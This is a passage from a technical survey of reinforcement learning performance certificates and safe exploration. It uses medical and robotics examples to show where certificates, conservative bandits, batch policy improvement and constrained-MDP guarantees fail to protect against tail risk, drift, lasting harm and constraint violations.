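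Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, chooses a target b before each episode. After every reward it subtracts that reward from the target and treats the remainder as part of the state. The best action can then depend on the rewards so far, and the algorithm can plan backwards as UBEV does, except that it minimises the expected shortfall from the target.

For bandits, Wang and colleagues match their lower bound whatever the distribution of rewards. For longer episodes, they match it only if the total reward varies continuously, which excludes a treatment of several steps that ends in either recovery or failure. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes this condition without changing the algorithm. A target of zero always has zero shortfall, so the algorithm picks a higher target only if its optimistic estimate of the average shortfall there is at most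 τ. Since the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed its average. The variance is therefore at most τ plus the error in the estimate, whatever the distribution of rewards. But for five states, three actions, ten steps and τ = 0.01, the improved rate takes over only after about 22 billion episodes by Chen's conditions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

CVaR-UCBVI comes close to providing a tail certificate. Before each episode it computes a lower and an upper estimate of the shortfall, much as ORLC computes two values for the return. If both estimates are valid, they also give an interval for the CVaR of the next policy. But computing that interval requires dividing by τ, so at τ = 0.01 an uncertainty of 0.001 in the shortfall becomes 0.1 in the CVaR. Chen's theorem covers only the cumulative regret over a number of episodes fixed in advance, and does not bound how many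 of these intervals can be wide.

Other work on risk has the same form. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds regret for a broad class of objectives that includes CVaR. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fei, Yang and colleagues replace the average of R with the exponential utility (1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)]. A negative β gives bad episodes extra weight. With β = −1, the policy with the disasters scores 8.84 instead of 9.999. They prove that any algorithm whose regret grows as √T must have regret that is exponential in the size of β and in the horizon, so this objective again requires more data.

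*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) produces certificates for exponential utility, which are lower bounds on a policy's score when an adversary may disturb the states. It estimates each bound by running a given policy, smoothed with random noise, on many perturbed trajectories. An agent that changes its policy after every episode would have to repeat all those runs each time.

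### Bounding the whole distribution

An operator could ask for bounds on the whole distribution of rewards instead of choosing one risk measure. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute these from records collected under other policies. They weight each recorded episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy, as Thomas and colleagues did for average returns. To estimate the probability that the new policy earns at most ν, they add up the weights of the episodes with a reward of at most ν and divide by the total number of episodes. They compute confidence intervals for this probability at several values of ν. Because the probability can't fall as ν rises, they can join the intervals into a band that covers every value of ν. The band gives bounds on the mean, median, variance and CVaR that all hold together with probability at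 least 1 − δ.

They tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a simulated recommender system and a navigation task. The bounds on variance and CVaR needed more data than those on the median, because variance and CVaR depend on rare outcomes. This is hard to avoid, since even with records from the policy being evaluated, an operator needs about 30,000 episodes in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes.

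The method also assumes that the recorded episodes are independent, but during learning each policy depends on what happened in earlier episodes. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes this assumption for problems with one step. Its bands hold simultaneously for all times and quantiles. The policy that collects the data may keep learning, but the policy under evaluation must be fixed. The learner must also give a positive probability to every action that the evaluated policy might take, which rules out optimistic algorithms such as ORLC.

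In a clinic with two treatments and no contexts, these limits hardly matter. The clinic can keep a time-uniform band for each treatment from that treatment's own patients, split δ between the two, and announce the relevant band before treating each patient. With several steps, there are too many policies for this to be possible. A longer treatment would need bounds that allow actions to affect later states and that hold for a whole family of policies at once. Waudby-Smith and colleagues list both extensions as open problems.

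Progress since then has mostly concerned fixed policies. In *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) construct intervals, valid at all sample sizes, for the quantiles of a policy's total reward. The intervals shrink at the rate √(ln ln T/T), like UBEV's, and Cheng and Zhang prove that this rate is the best possible. They approximate the distribution by m quantiles, the lowest at level 1/(2m). Representing a disaster of probability one in 10,000 therefore takes about 5,000 quantiles for every state.

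Conformal prediction gives an interval for the realised reward itself. It takes any method of predicting rewards, measures its errors on episodes that weren't used to train it, and uses those errors to set the width of the interval for the next episode. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) applies this to sequential decisions and predicts an individual's outcome instead of an average. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends it to tasks with no fixed end, and aims to show the range of plausible outcomes for a patient before anyone uses the policy.

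Such an interval contains the realised reward with a chosen probability, say 95%. For the policy with the disasters, an interval from 9.9 to 10 meets this requirement because it's wrong in only one episode in 10,000, though those are the episodes that matter. It would also meet a requirement of 99.99%. At any higher coverage, the interval must include the disasters and run from 0 to 10. That is the full range, so the operator learns nothing from it.

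So none of these methods gives a proven bound on the tail before each episode for a multi-step policy that the agent is still learning. ORLC gives certificates before each episode, but they cover only the average.

### A small gap to a harmful optimum

An optimality certificate compares the next policy with the best available one, so it can be tiny when both are harmful. Suppose a clinic must give every patient one of two treatments, which succeed in 20% and 10% of patients, although 40% would recover untreated. After a million patients on the better treatment, ORLC's refined optimality certificate is about 0.005, which is correct because no policy open to the clinic does better. If the clinic could also leave patients untreated, the better treatment's optimality gap would be 0.2, and no valid certificate could be smaller.

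Steier defines a certificate only as a bound on this gap and advises deploying a policy once the certificate is below a tolerance, which would allow the harmful treatment.

The return certificate would show the problem, since it would run from 0.198 to 0.202. Dann and colleagues have such cases in mind when they write that a medical user would need to intervene unless the policy achieves a minimum outcome. They recommend the optimality certificate for other purposes, such as assessing how much a trading algorithm could lose because it is still in training.

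The return certificate helps only if the reward records the harm. If the reward is 1 whenever an infection clears up, a treatment that cures 70% of patients and damages the kidneys of one in ten gets a certificate around 0.7. More data will narrow this certificate, but it still won't reflect the kidney damage.

Adding the harm to the reward also has a drawback, because the theory requires bounded rewards. Suppose a death should count as much as 1,000 headaches. If a death lowers the reward by the full point, a headache lowers it by only 0.001. In the two-treatment clinic, getting the certificate down to 0.001 takes about 24 million patients on one treatment. A separate constraint on deaths would avoid putting both on one scale.

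### When the environment changes

Every certificate so far assumes that the same action in the same situation has the same probability of each outcome in every episode. Suppose treatment 1 succeeds 70% of the time for its first 10,000 patients and 30% of the time after that, perhaps because of a new strain of the disease. After 1,000 more patients on treatment 1, 7,300 recoveries have been recorded among 11,000 patients, or 66%. ORLC's refined return certificate runs from 0.64 to 0.69. Its optimality certificate is below 0.05, but the true gap to treatment 2, which still succeeds half the time, is 0.2.

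Both certificates are false for every patient who gets treatment 1 after the change. The failure probability δ doesn't cover this error or a wrong model class. In the simulated shift that ORLC-SI handled well, the mix of contexts changed, but the chances of each outcome within a context stayed the same.

The clinic recovers slowly. As treatment 1's record gets worse, optimism leads the clinic to try treatment 2 more often. But treatment 1's recorded success rate falls to 50% only after another 10,000 patients have received it. If treatment 1 were the clinic's only treatment, its interval would not contain the true rate of 0.3 again until about 2.8 million patients had received it.

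ORLC can also permanently miss an improvement in a treatment it no longer uses. Suppose instead that treatment 1 stays at 0.7 while treatment 2 improves from 0.5 to 0.9 after the clinic has stopped using it. ORLC updates its interval for treatment 2 only when a patient receives it, so the clinic never tries it again. After a million patients on treatment 1, the optimality certificate is about 0.005, but the true gap is 0.2. UCRL2 and UCBVI would eventually retry treatment 2 and could discover the improvement. They never stop retrying, which rules out a Uniform-PAC guarantee but gives them some protection if the environment changes.

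Waudby-Smith and colleagues show a similar failure in a simulation, where an interval built for a constant average stops containing the true value after an abrupt change at time 1,000. They also derive intervals that stay valid when the average changes, but these cover the average over all times so far. For the clinic that average is 0.66, so an interval from 0.64 to 0.69 could correctly describe the past 11,000 patients and still be badly wrong about the next one.

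Chandak and colleagues offer two remedies, each requiring an assumption about the change. If no probability in the reward distribution is guaranteed to shift by more than a known amount, they can widen the band by that amount. In the clinic, that amount would have to be 0.4, and the interval would then run from about 0.24 to 1. If the change is gradual, they fit a trend to the past and forecast the distribution for the next episode.

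In a test on a recommender system with five items whose appeal drifted over 1,000 episodes, the bounds that ignored the drift failed to contain the true distribution for the next episode, and were far off when the drift was fast. The forecasts were more accurate, but their intervals are only approximate and were wider than necessary when nothing changed. A forecast from a smooth trend also can't predict a sudden drop like the one in the clinic.

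A simpler response is to discard old data. If the clinic uses only the latest 1,000 outcomes for each treatment, the outcomes from before the change are gone after 1,000 more patients. But its certificates can then never fall below about 0.14, even if nothing ever changes.

### When damage outlasts the episode

The reset limits the loss from any one episode to H, and the next episode starts as if nothing had happened. This assumption is reasonable for a failed treatment but not for every harm.

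The disaster from the beginning of this section becomes far more serious if the reset fails. Suppose a robot is meant to run for 100,000 episodes worth up to 10 points each, and one episode in 10,000 ends in a crash. If someone can replace the robot after each crash, the crashes lose about 100 points out of a million. If the first crash destroys the only robot, the run lasts about 10,000 episodes on average and loses roughly 900,000 points. The chance of completing all 100,000 episodes is about 0.005%. In both cases, a certificate that assumes the reset works is around 9.999 before every episode up to the first crash.

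Damage can also build up slowly. Treatment 1 might be an antibiotic that breeds resistance, and each use might lower the success rates of both treatments by one in a million for all later patients. Treatment 1's success rate for the next patient is still always 0.2 higher than treatment 2's. A clinic that gives treatment 1 to everyone therefore has an optimality gap of zero in every episode, with no regret and no mistakes.

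After 500,000 patients, treatment 1's success rate has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2 and treatment 2's from 0.5 to 0. The clinic has cured about 225,000 people. If it had used treatment 2 from the start, it would have cured about 250,000 and both treatments would still work. The mistake count does not include this loss because, like Kakade's count for learning without resets, it measures the agent's performance only from the situation the agent is already in.

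ORLC's return certificate would also be false. It would run from about 0.447 to 0.453 because the average over all 500,000 patients is 0.45. The next patient's chance is 0.2, which is outside that range.

The clinic can repair the return certificate if it can measure the damage. ORLC-SI allows an adversary to choose the contexts, so they may depend on the clinic's own past actions. If the context includes the number of times the clinic has used the antibiotic, the success rates are linear in the context and the certificate for the next patient is valid. It would show a return that keeps falling towards 0.2. The optimality certificate would still cover only the clinic's options for this one patient, and the antibiotic would still be the best of them.

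To count the harm to later patients, the clinic would have to treat the whole run as a single episode with 500,000 steps. The damage would then be part of the state, and a policy that saves the antibiotic could have a higher return. But Uniform-PAC and IPOC bounds limit the number of bad episodes, which doesn't help when the clinic has only one episode.

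## What can an operator do when the certificate is poor?

Dann and colleagues leave it to people to decide how to respond to a poor certificate. A doctor can choose a patient's treatment instead of leaving it to the algorithm. An automated customer service can charge less when the optimality certificate exceeds a threshold, because it can't guarantee good service. Steier proposes a stricter rule: use a policy only once its certificate is below a tolerance. If the certificate stays large, Steier advises giving the algorithm more data.

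These responses affect learning differently. A customer who pays less still gets the algorithm's policy, so the episode adds data and later certificates shrink. When a doctor takes over, the algorithm doesn't try the policy it proposed. Dann and colleagues prove their theorems only for an algorithm that always plays the policy it has certified. They describe their approach as exposing the impact of exploration rather than restricting it.

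### Discounts have a limited cost

If an operator gives a discount whenever the certificate exceeds a threshold, a mistake IPOC bound limits the number of discounts. For example, a call centre that chooses between two scripts faces the same problem as the clinic with two treatments, where ORLC's refined certificate can exceed 0.2 in at most 1,032 episodes. A €5 discount for each of those episodes costs at most €5,160, however many customers call. If the discount is instead proportional to the certificate, a cumulative IPOC bound limits the total cost.

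With contexts, certificates above 0.2 may keep appearing. But the sum of ORLC-SI's certificates over T episodes grows at most on the order of √T, and the number of certificates above 0.2 is at most five times that sum. The average discount per customer therefore still tends to zero.

### A gate can stop learning for ever

Taking over has no such limit. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) call the general difficulty a "chicken-and-egg problem", because an algorithm that isn't allowed to explore can't find out what is safe. Neither Dann and colleagues nor Steier works out what this means for certificates, so the analysis of gates here doesn't come from their papers.

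Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have recovered on treatment 1. Treatment 2 is new and, unknown to the clinic, succeeds 90% of the time. A gate lets the algorithm treat a patient only if the lower end of the return certificate is at least 0.5. Otherwise a doctor uses treatment 1.

The interval for treatment 2 runs from 0 to 1. ORLC is optimistic, so it proposes treatment 2, and the gate blocks the proposal because the lower end is 0. The doctor then gives the patient treatment 1, which adds no data on treatment 2, so ORLC proposes treatment 2 again for the next patient and the gate blocks it again. After a million more patients treated by the doctor, about 200,000 fewer have recovered than would have on treatment 2. The gate would have allowed treatment 2 after 30 patients had received it, if 27 of them had recovered.

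A clinic without any records can't start, because treatment 1 also begins with the interval from 0 to 1, and its lower end reaches 0.5 only after about 125 patients. A gate on the optimality certificate has the same problem, since an untried treatment has a certificate of 1.

ORLC's bound doesn't rule this out. It limits how many episodes ORLC can play with a large certificate, because each one played adds data. A blocked episode adds no data on the proposed policy, so the number of takeovers can grow without limit. The certificates remain valid, since the interval from 0 to 1 contains 0.9, but they no longer shrink.

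Steier's advice to collect more data works if the data can come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or a trial with volunteers. In such a trial, the gate protects later patients but not the volunteers. In other cases a permanent block may be acceptable. A hospital might want the algorithm to treat common patients and doctors to treat all unusual ones, even if the algorithm never learns to treat the unusual ones.

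### Letting some episodes through

The gate could also give each episode it would otherwise block a 10% chance of going through, which restores learning. In the two-treatment clinic, ORLC still plays at most 1,032 episodes with a certificate above 0.2, so a gate at that level leads to at most about 9,300 takeovers on average. The limit on risky episodes stays the same, but they are spread over a longer time.

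Another option is to learn from what the doctors do. If they sometimes use treatment 2, its interval narrows and the gate can open without any risk from the algorithm's choices. But the doctors' records can be misleading. Suppose treatment 2 cures 50% of all patients but 80% of the strongest, and doctors give it only to patients who look strong. ORLC's interval would settle around 0.8, which is wrong for the average patient. To prevent this, the clinic has to record what the doctors saw as part of the context, or choose at random which patients get treatment 2.

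### Exploring on a budget

Wu and colleagues let an algorithm take risks with what it has already earned. In their example, a company wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. One action is the default, with a known average reward μ₀. After every round t, the average rewards of all the actions chosen so far must add up to at least

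(1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where α is the share the company can afford to lose. The budget is the amount by which the sum exceeds this minimum. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, like any optimistic algorithm.
2. It computes what the budget would be after playing this action in a bad case, where every action so far is worth only the lower end of its current interval.
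3. If that budget is not negative, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the default.

Suppose the clinic's default treatment succeeds 70% of the time and α = 0.1. The required minimum is 0.63 successes per patient, so each default patient adds 0.07 to the budget. A new treatment might never work, so its first trial could use up 0.63 of the budget, which is the amount nine default patients add.

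These figures are independent calculations using ORLC's refined widths, assuming that the recorded success rates match the true ones. If the new treatment succeeds 90% of the time, the clinic needs 65 default patients in all. After that, the budget never delays the trial again, because as the lower end of the new treatment's confidence interval rises, so does the value of past trials. If the new treatment succeeds only half the time, the clinic tries it on 125 patients before giving it up, and needs about 590 default patients to offset them. The trials result in 25 fewer recoveries than the default would have, half the loss the constraint allows over those 715 patients.

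Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which plays the default until the budget covers the highest regret the learning algorithm could have in the remaining time. If that regret is 1,000, the clinic must first treat about 14,300 patients with the default. In the worst case, BudgetFirst multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), or about 14 here. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case.

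The budget limits the total loss but doesn't protect the next patient. After 1,000 patients on the default treatment, the budget is 70, which is enough to give the next 111 patients a treatment that never works. *Conservative UCB* also doesn't label which of its choices are trials, although the clinic could easily record this.

Later work varies the constraint. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends it to problems with contexts, first with known baseline rewards and then with unknown ones. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes an algorithm that must satisfy the constraint only at preset checkpoints. Its budget can be negative between checkpoints, so it would not suit a company that needs the cash every day.

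### Budgets for longer episodes

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the budget to decision processes with several steps, which first required choosing what the budget should measure. No algorithm can guarantee a budget based on realised rewards, because even the optimal policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. An average over all possible runs doesn't work either, because the algorithm sees only one run and can't estimate that average well.

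They therefore count the expected returns of the policies that the algorithm actually plays. In the episodic setting, after every episode k,

ρ(π₁) + … + ρ(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × ρ(π_b),

where π_b is the baseline policy. The algorithm computes an optimistic policy and a lower bound on its performance, and plays the baseline if the optimistic policy could break the condition.

The lower end of ORLC's return certificate could provide the lower bound that this condition needs. While that lower end is zero, at most a share α of episodes can explore, regardless of the baseline's return. With α = 0.1, running 10,000 exploratory episodes requires at least 100,000 episodes in total. The algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues still learns from the baseline episodes, because it estimates a model of the environment and can use data from any policy.

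Without resets, playing the baseline may not rebuild the budget, because an exploratory policy can leave the agent in a state where even the baseline does badly for a while. For this setting, Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so their method doesn't cover a robot that can destroy itself.

### Testing a policy before switching

Dann and colleagues contrast their certificates with methods that aim for steady improvement by working in batches. One of these is *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, who also developed the off-policy evaluation method described earlier. The basic loop has four steps:

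1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Use the records to choose a candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return, with records that played no part in choosing it.
4. Switch if this bound is at least the current policy's return. Otherwise, keep the current policy and collect another batch.

In the clinic, suppose a random 10% of patients get the new treatment and the rest get the default, which is known to succeed 70% of the time. If the new treatment succeeds 90% of the time, about 38 patients must get it for Hoeffding's inequality to show with 95% confidence that it is better, so a batch of 380 patients is enough. If it succeeds 72% of the time, the batch must include about 37,500 patients.

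The test needs the random 10% because if every patient had received the default, the records would contain nothing about the new treatment, and no candidate that uses it could pass. The gate has the same problem. Garcelon and colleagues note that batch methods often require the baseline to explore a lot. The patients in the 10% bear the risk of that exploration, and the test doesn't protect them.

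The chances of a wrong switch also add up over repeated tests, so later tests need smaller failure probabilities.

### Stopping once the certificate is good enough

In best-policy identification, a learner explores until it can name a policy within ε of the best. A certificate of ε or less can serve as the stopping rule. Ménard and colleagues published BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm for this task, in 2021. According to *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Li and Cheung, 2026), BPI-UCBVI improved the dependence on the number of states by adapting an algorithm designed for low regret.

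An operator may care more about a minimum return than about how close a policy is to the best one. Suppose a treatment must cure at least 60% of patients. If the best available treatment cures 70%, finding one within ε = 0.1 of it is enough, but if the best cures 61%, ε has to be 0.01. The operator doesn't know the best cure rate and so can't choose the right ε.

Li and Cheung study this problem with an algorithm, BEE-GPI, that has to find a policy with a return of at least μ₀ or report that none exists. It works in phases, each with up to two stages. In the first stage, it explores optimistically and computes an upper and a lower value, much as ORLC does. It stops exploring when the lower value is above μ₀ by a small margin, when the upper value falls below μ₀, or when the phase runs out of episodes. If it has found a candidate, it plays only that policy in the second stage and computes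 a new lower bound from the fresh rewards.

The first stage can be quick because it is allowed to be wrong fairly often, with a probability of up to 1/3 in the first phase and 1/9 in the second. The second stage provides the confidence that the operator asked for. It only has to estimate one policy's average return, so the part of the expected search time that depends on δ is of order

(H²/(ρ* − μ₀)²) × log(1/δ),

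which doesn't contain the number of states or actions. If μ₀ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and the candidate cures 70% of patients, their formula gives 242 patients for the second stage in the first phase. A threshold of 0.65 would need more than 16 times as many. If the best return exactly equals the threshold, the expected search time is infinite.

Reporting that no policy is good enough is harder, because the first stage has to rule out every policy with high confidence, and testing one candidate can't do that.

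Stopping rules protect whoever uses the final policy, but a patient treated during the search may get a treatment far below the threshold. These methods therefore fit best where exploration does little harm, such as in a simulator.

### When violations cancel out

An operator may also need to limit some harm separately from the reward. In a constrained MDP, each constraint has its own reward and minimum return. Regret can be low even when policies violate constraints, because a policy that breaks a constraint may have a higher return on the main reward than any permitted policy.

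Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and never damages the kidneys. Treatment B cures 90% but damages the kidneys of 20%. The clinic must keep the risk of kidney damage at or below 10%. The best permitted policy gives each patient A or B with equal probability, which cures 70% on average.

Suppose the clinic alternates between A and B. The risk is 0.1 below the limit for patients on A and 0.1 above it for patients on B, so the total violation is zero. The optimality gaps also cancel, because A's cure rate is 0.2 below that of the best permitted policy and B's is 0.2 above it. Both kinds of regret are zero, although every second patient faces twice the permitted risk. If only positive differences count, the regret over a million patients is 100,000 cures, and the total violation is 50,000 cases of kidney damage.

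Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, point out that most earlier regret bounds for primal-dual algorithms allow this cancellation. These algorithms penalize violations and adjust the penalty as they learn. In the clinic, A and B are equally attractive when the penalty is 2 cures per case of kidney damage. When the penalty is lower, the clinic gives everyone B, and the violations raise the penalty. Once it passes 2, the clinic gives everyone A, and the penalty falls. The clinic can keep switching between the two and never settle on the half-and-half policy.

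### Uniform-PAC with constraints

Kitamura and colleagues extend Uniform-PAC to constrained problems by counting optimality gaps above ε and constraint violations above ε, and requiring both counts to stay below the bound. Violations can't cancel in a count, so the alternating clinic fails this test. Their algorithm, UOpt-RPGPD, is the first to pass it and combines three changes.

First, it adds a small reward for choosing actions at random and a penalty that depends on the multiplier on violations. The half-and-half policy then becomes the only best response when the multiplier is 2, instead of one of many. Second, its exploration bonus, like UBEV's, grows with ln ln n instead of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Third, it gradually reduces τ, the weight on the added reward and penalty, because a fixed weight leads to a slightly wrong policy. In the kidney example, its formula with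 τ fixed at 0.01 would lead to giving B to about 60% of patients, so 12% would suffer kidney damage.

The number of mistakes of either kind is at most of order

S^3.5 × A² × H²⁵ × (1 + N)^3.5 / (b⁷ε⁷),

up to logarithms, where N is the number of constraints and b is the margin by which some policy can satisfy all of them. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 128. With five states, three actions, ten steps, one constraint and b = 1, the bound at ε = 1 is about 3 × 10²⁹ episodes, even without constants. The theorem proves that convergence is possible but doesn't give an operator a usable number.

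The regret bound grows as K^(6/7) over K episodes, whereas some algorithms that solve a linear program before each episode achieve √K. For a million episodes, these factors are about 139,000 and 1,000. Kitamura and colleagues don't know whether their slower rate comes from the proof or the method. They also discuss an algorithm by Müller and colleagues (2024) that rules out cancellation, but its regret grows as K^0.93 and its exploration bonus prevents a Uniform-PAC guarantee. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* has a slightly better rate in ε, but for a different guarantee, on the accuracy of the latest policy.

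In a simulation with 30 states, three actions and ten steps, UOpt-RPGPD converged, while the versions without the first change failed to converge or kept oscillating. The published curves come from one run, though other random seeds gave similar results. Kitamura and colleagues also reduced all exploration bonuses by a factor of 1,000 to make learning visible in a short run, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

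UOpt-RPGPD may violate the constraints while it explores. Kitamura and colleagues list two algorithms, OptPress-LP and DOPE, that avoid violations throughout learning but have no guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. Unless every policy is safe, an algorithm that must never violate a constraint needs a known safe policy for its first episode.

The bound on violations also gives an operator no warning about the next episode, but a certificate for the constraint could. ORLC's crudest lower width is valid for any policy, so the same backward calculation with the constraint's reward would give a lower bound on safety. The sharper widths rely on the policy being nearly optimal for the reward in question, so they wouldn't apply directly.

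The table compares what an operator gets from each method and has to supply.

| Method | What it bounds | When the operator gets a result | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with a discount | Return and gap of the next policy | Before each episode | A price for poor certificates |
| Certificate with a gate | Return and gap of the policies it lets through | Before each episode | A threshold, a fallback and another source of data |
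| Conservative exploration | Total shortfall from a baseline | Guarantee holds after every episode, without a warning before a bad one | A baseline policy and the share α |
| Batch policy improvement | Return of a candidate policy | After each batch | Records from a policy that explores |
| Best-policy identification | Gap of the final policy | Once, when exploration ends | A tolerance ε |
| Search for a good enough policy | Return of the final policy | Once, when the search ends | A minimum return μ₀ |
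| Constrained Uniform-PAC | Number of large gaps and large violations | Before learning, for the whole run | Limits for each constraint and the margin b |
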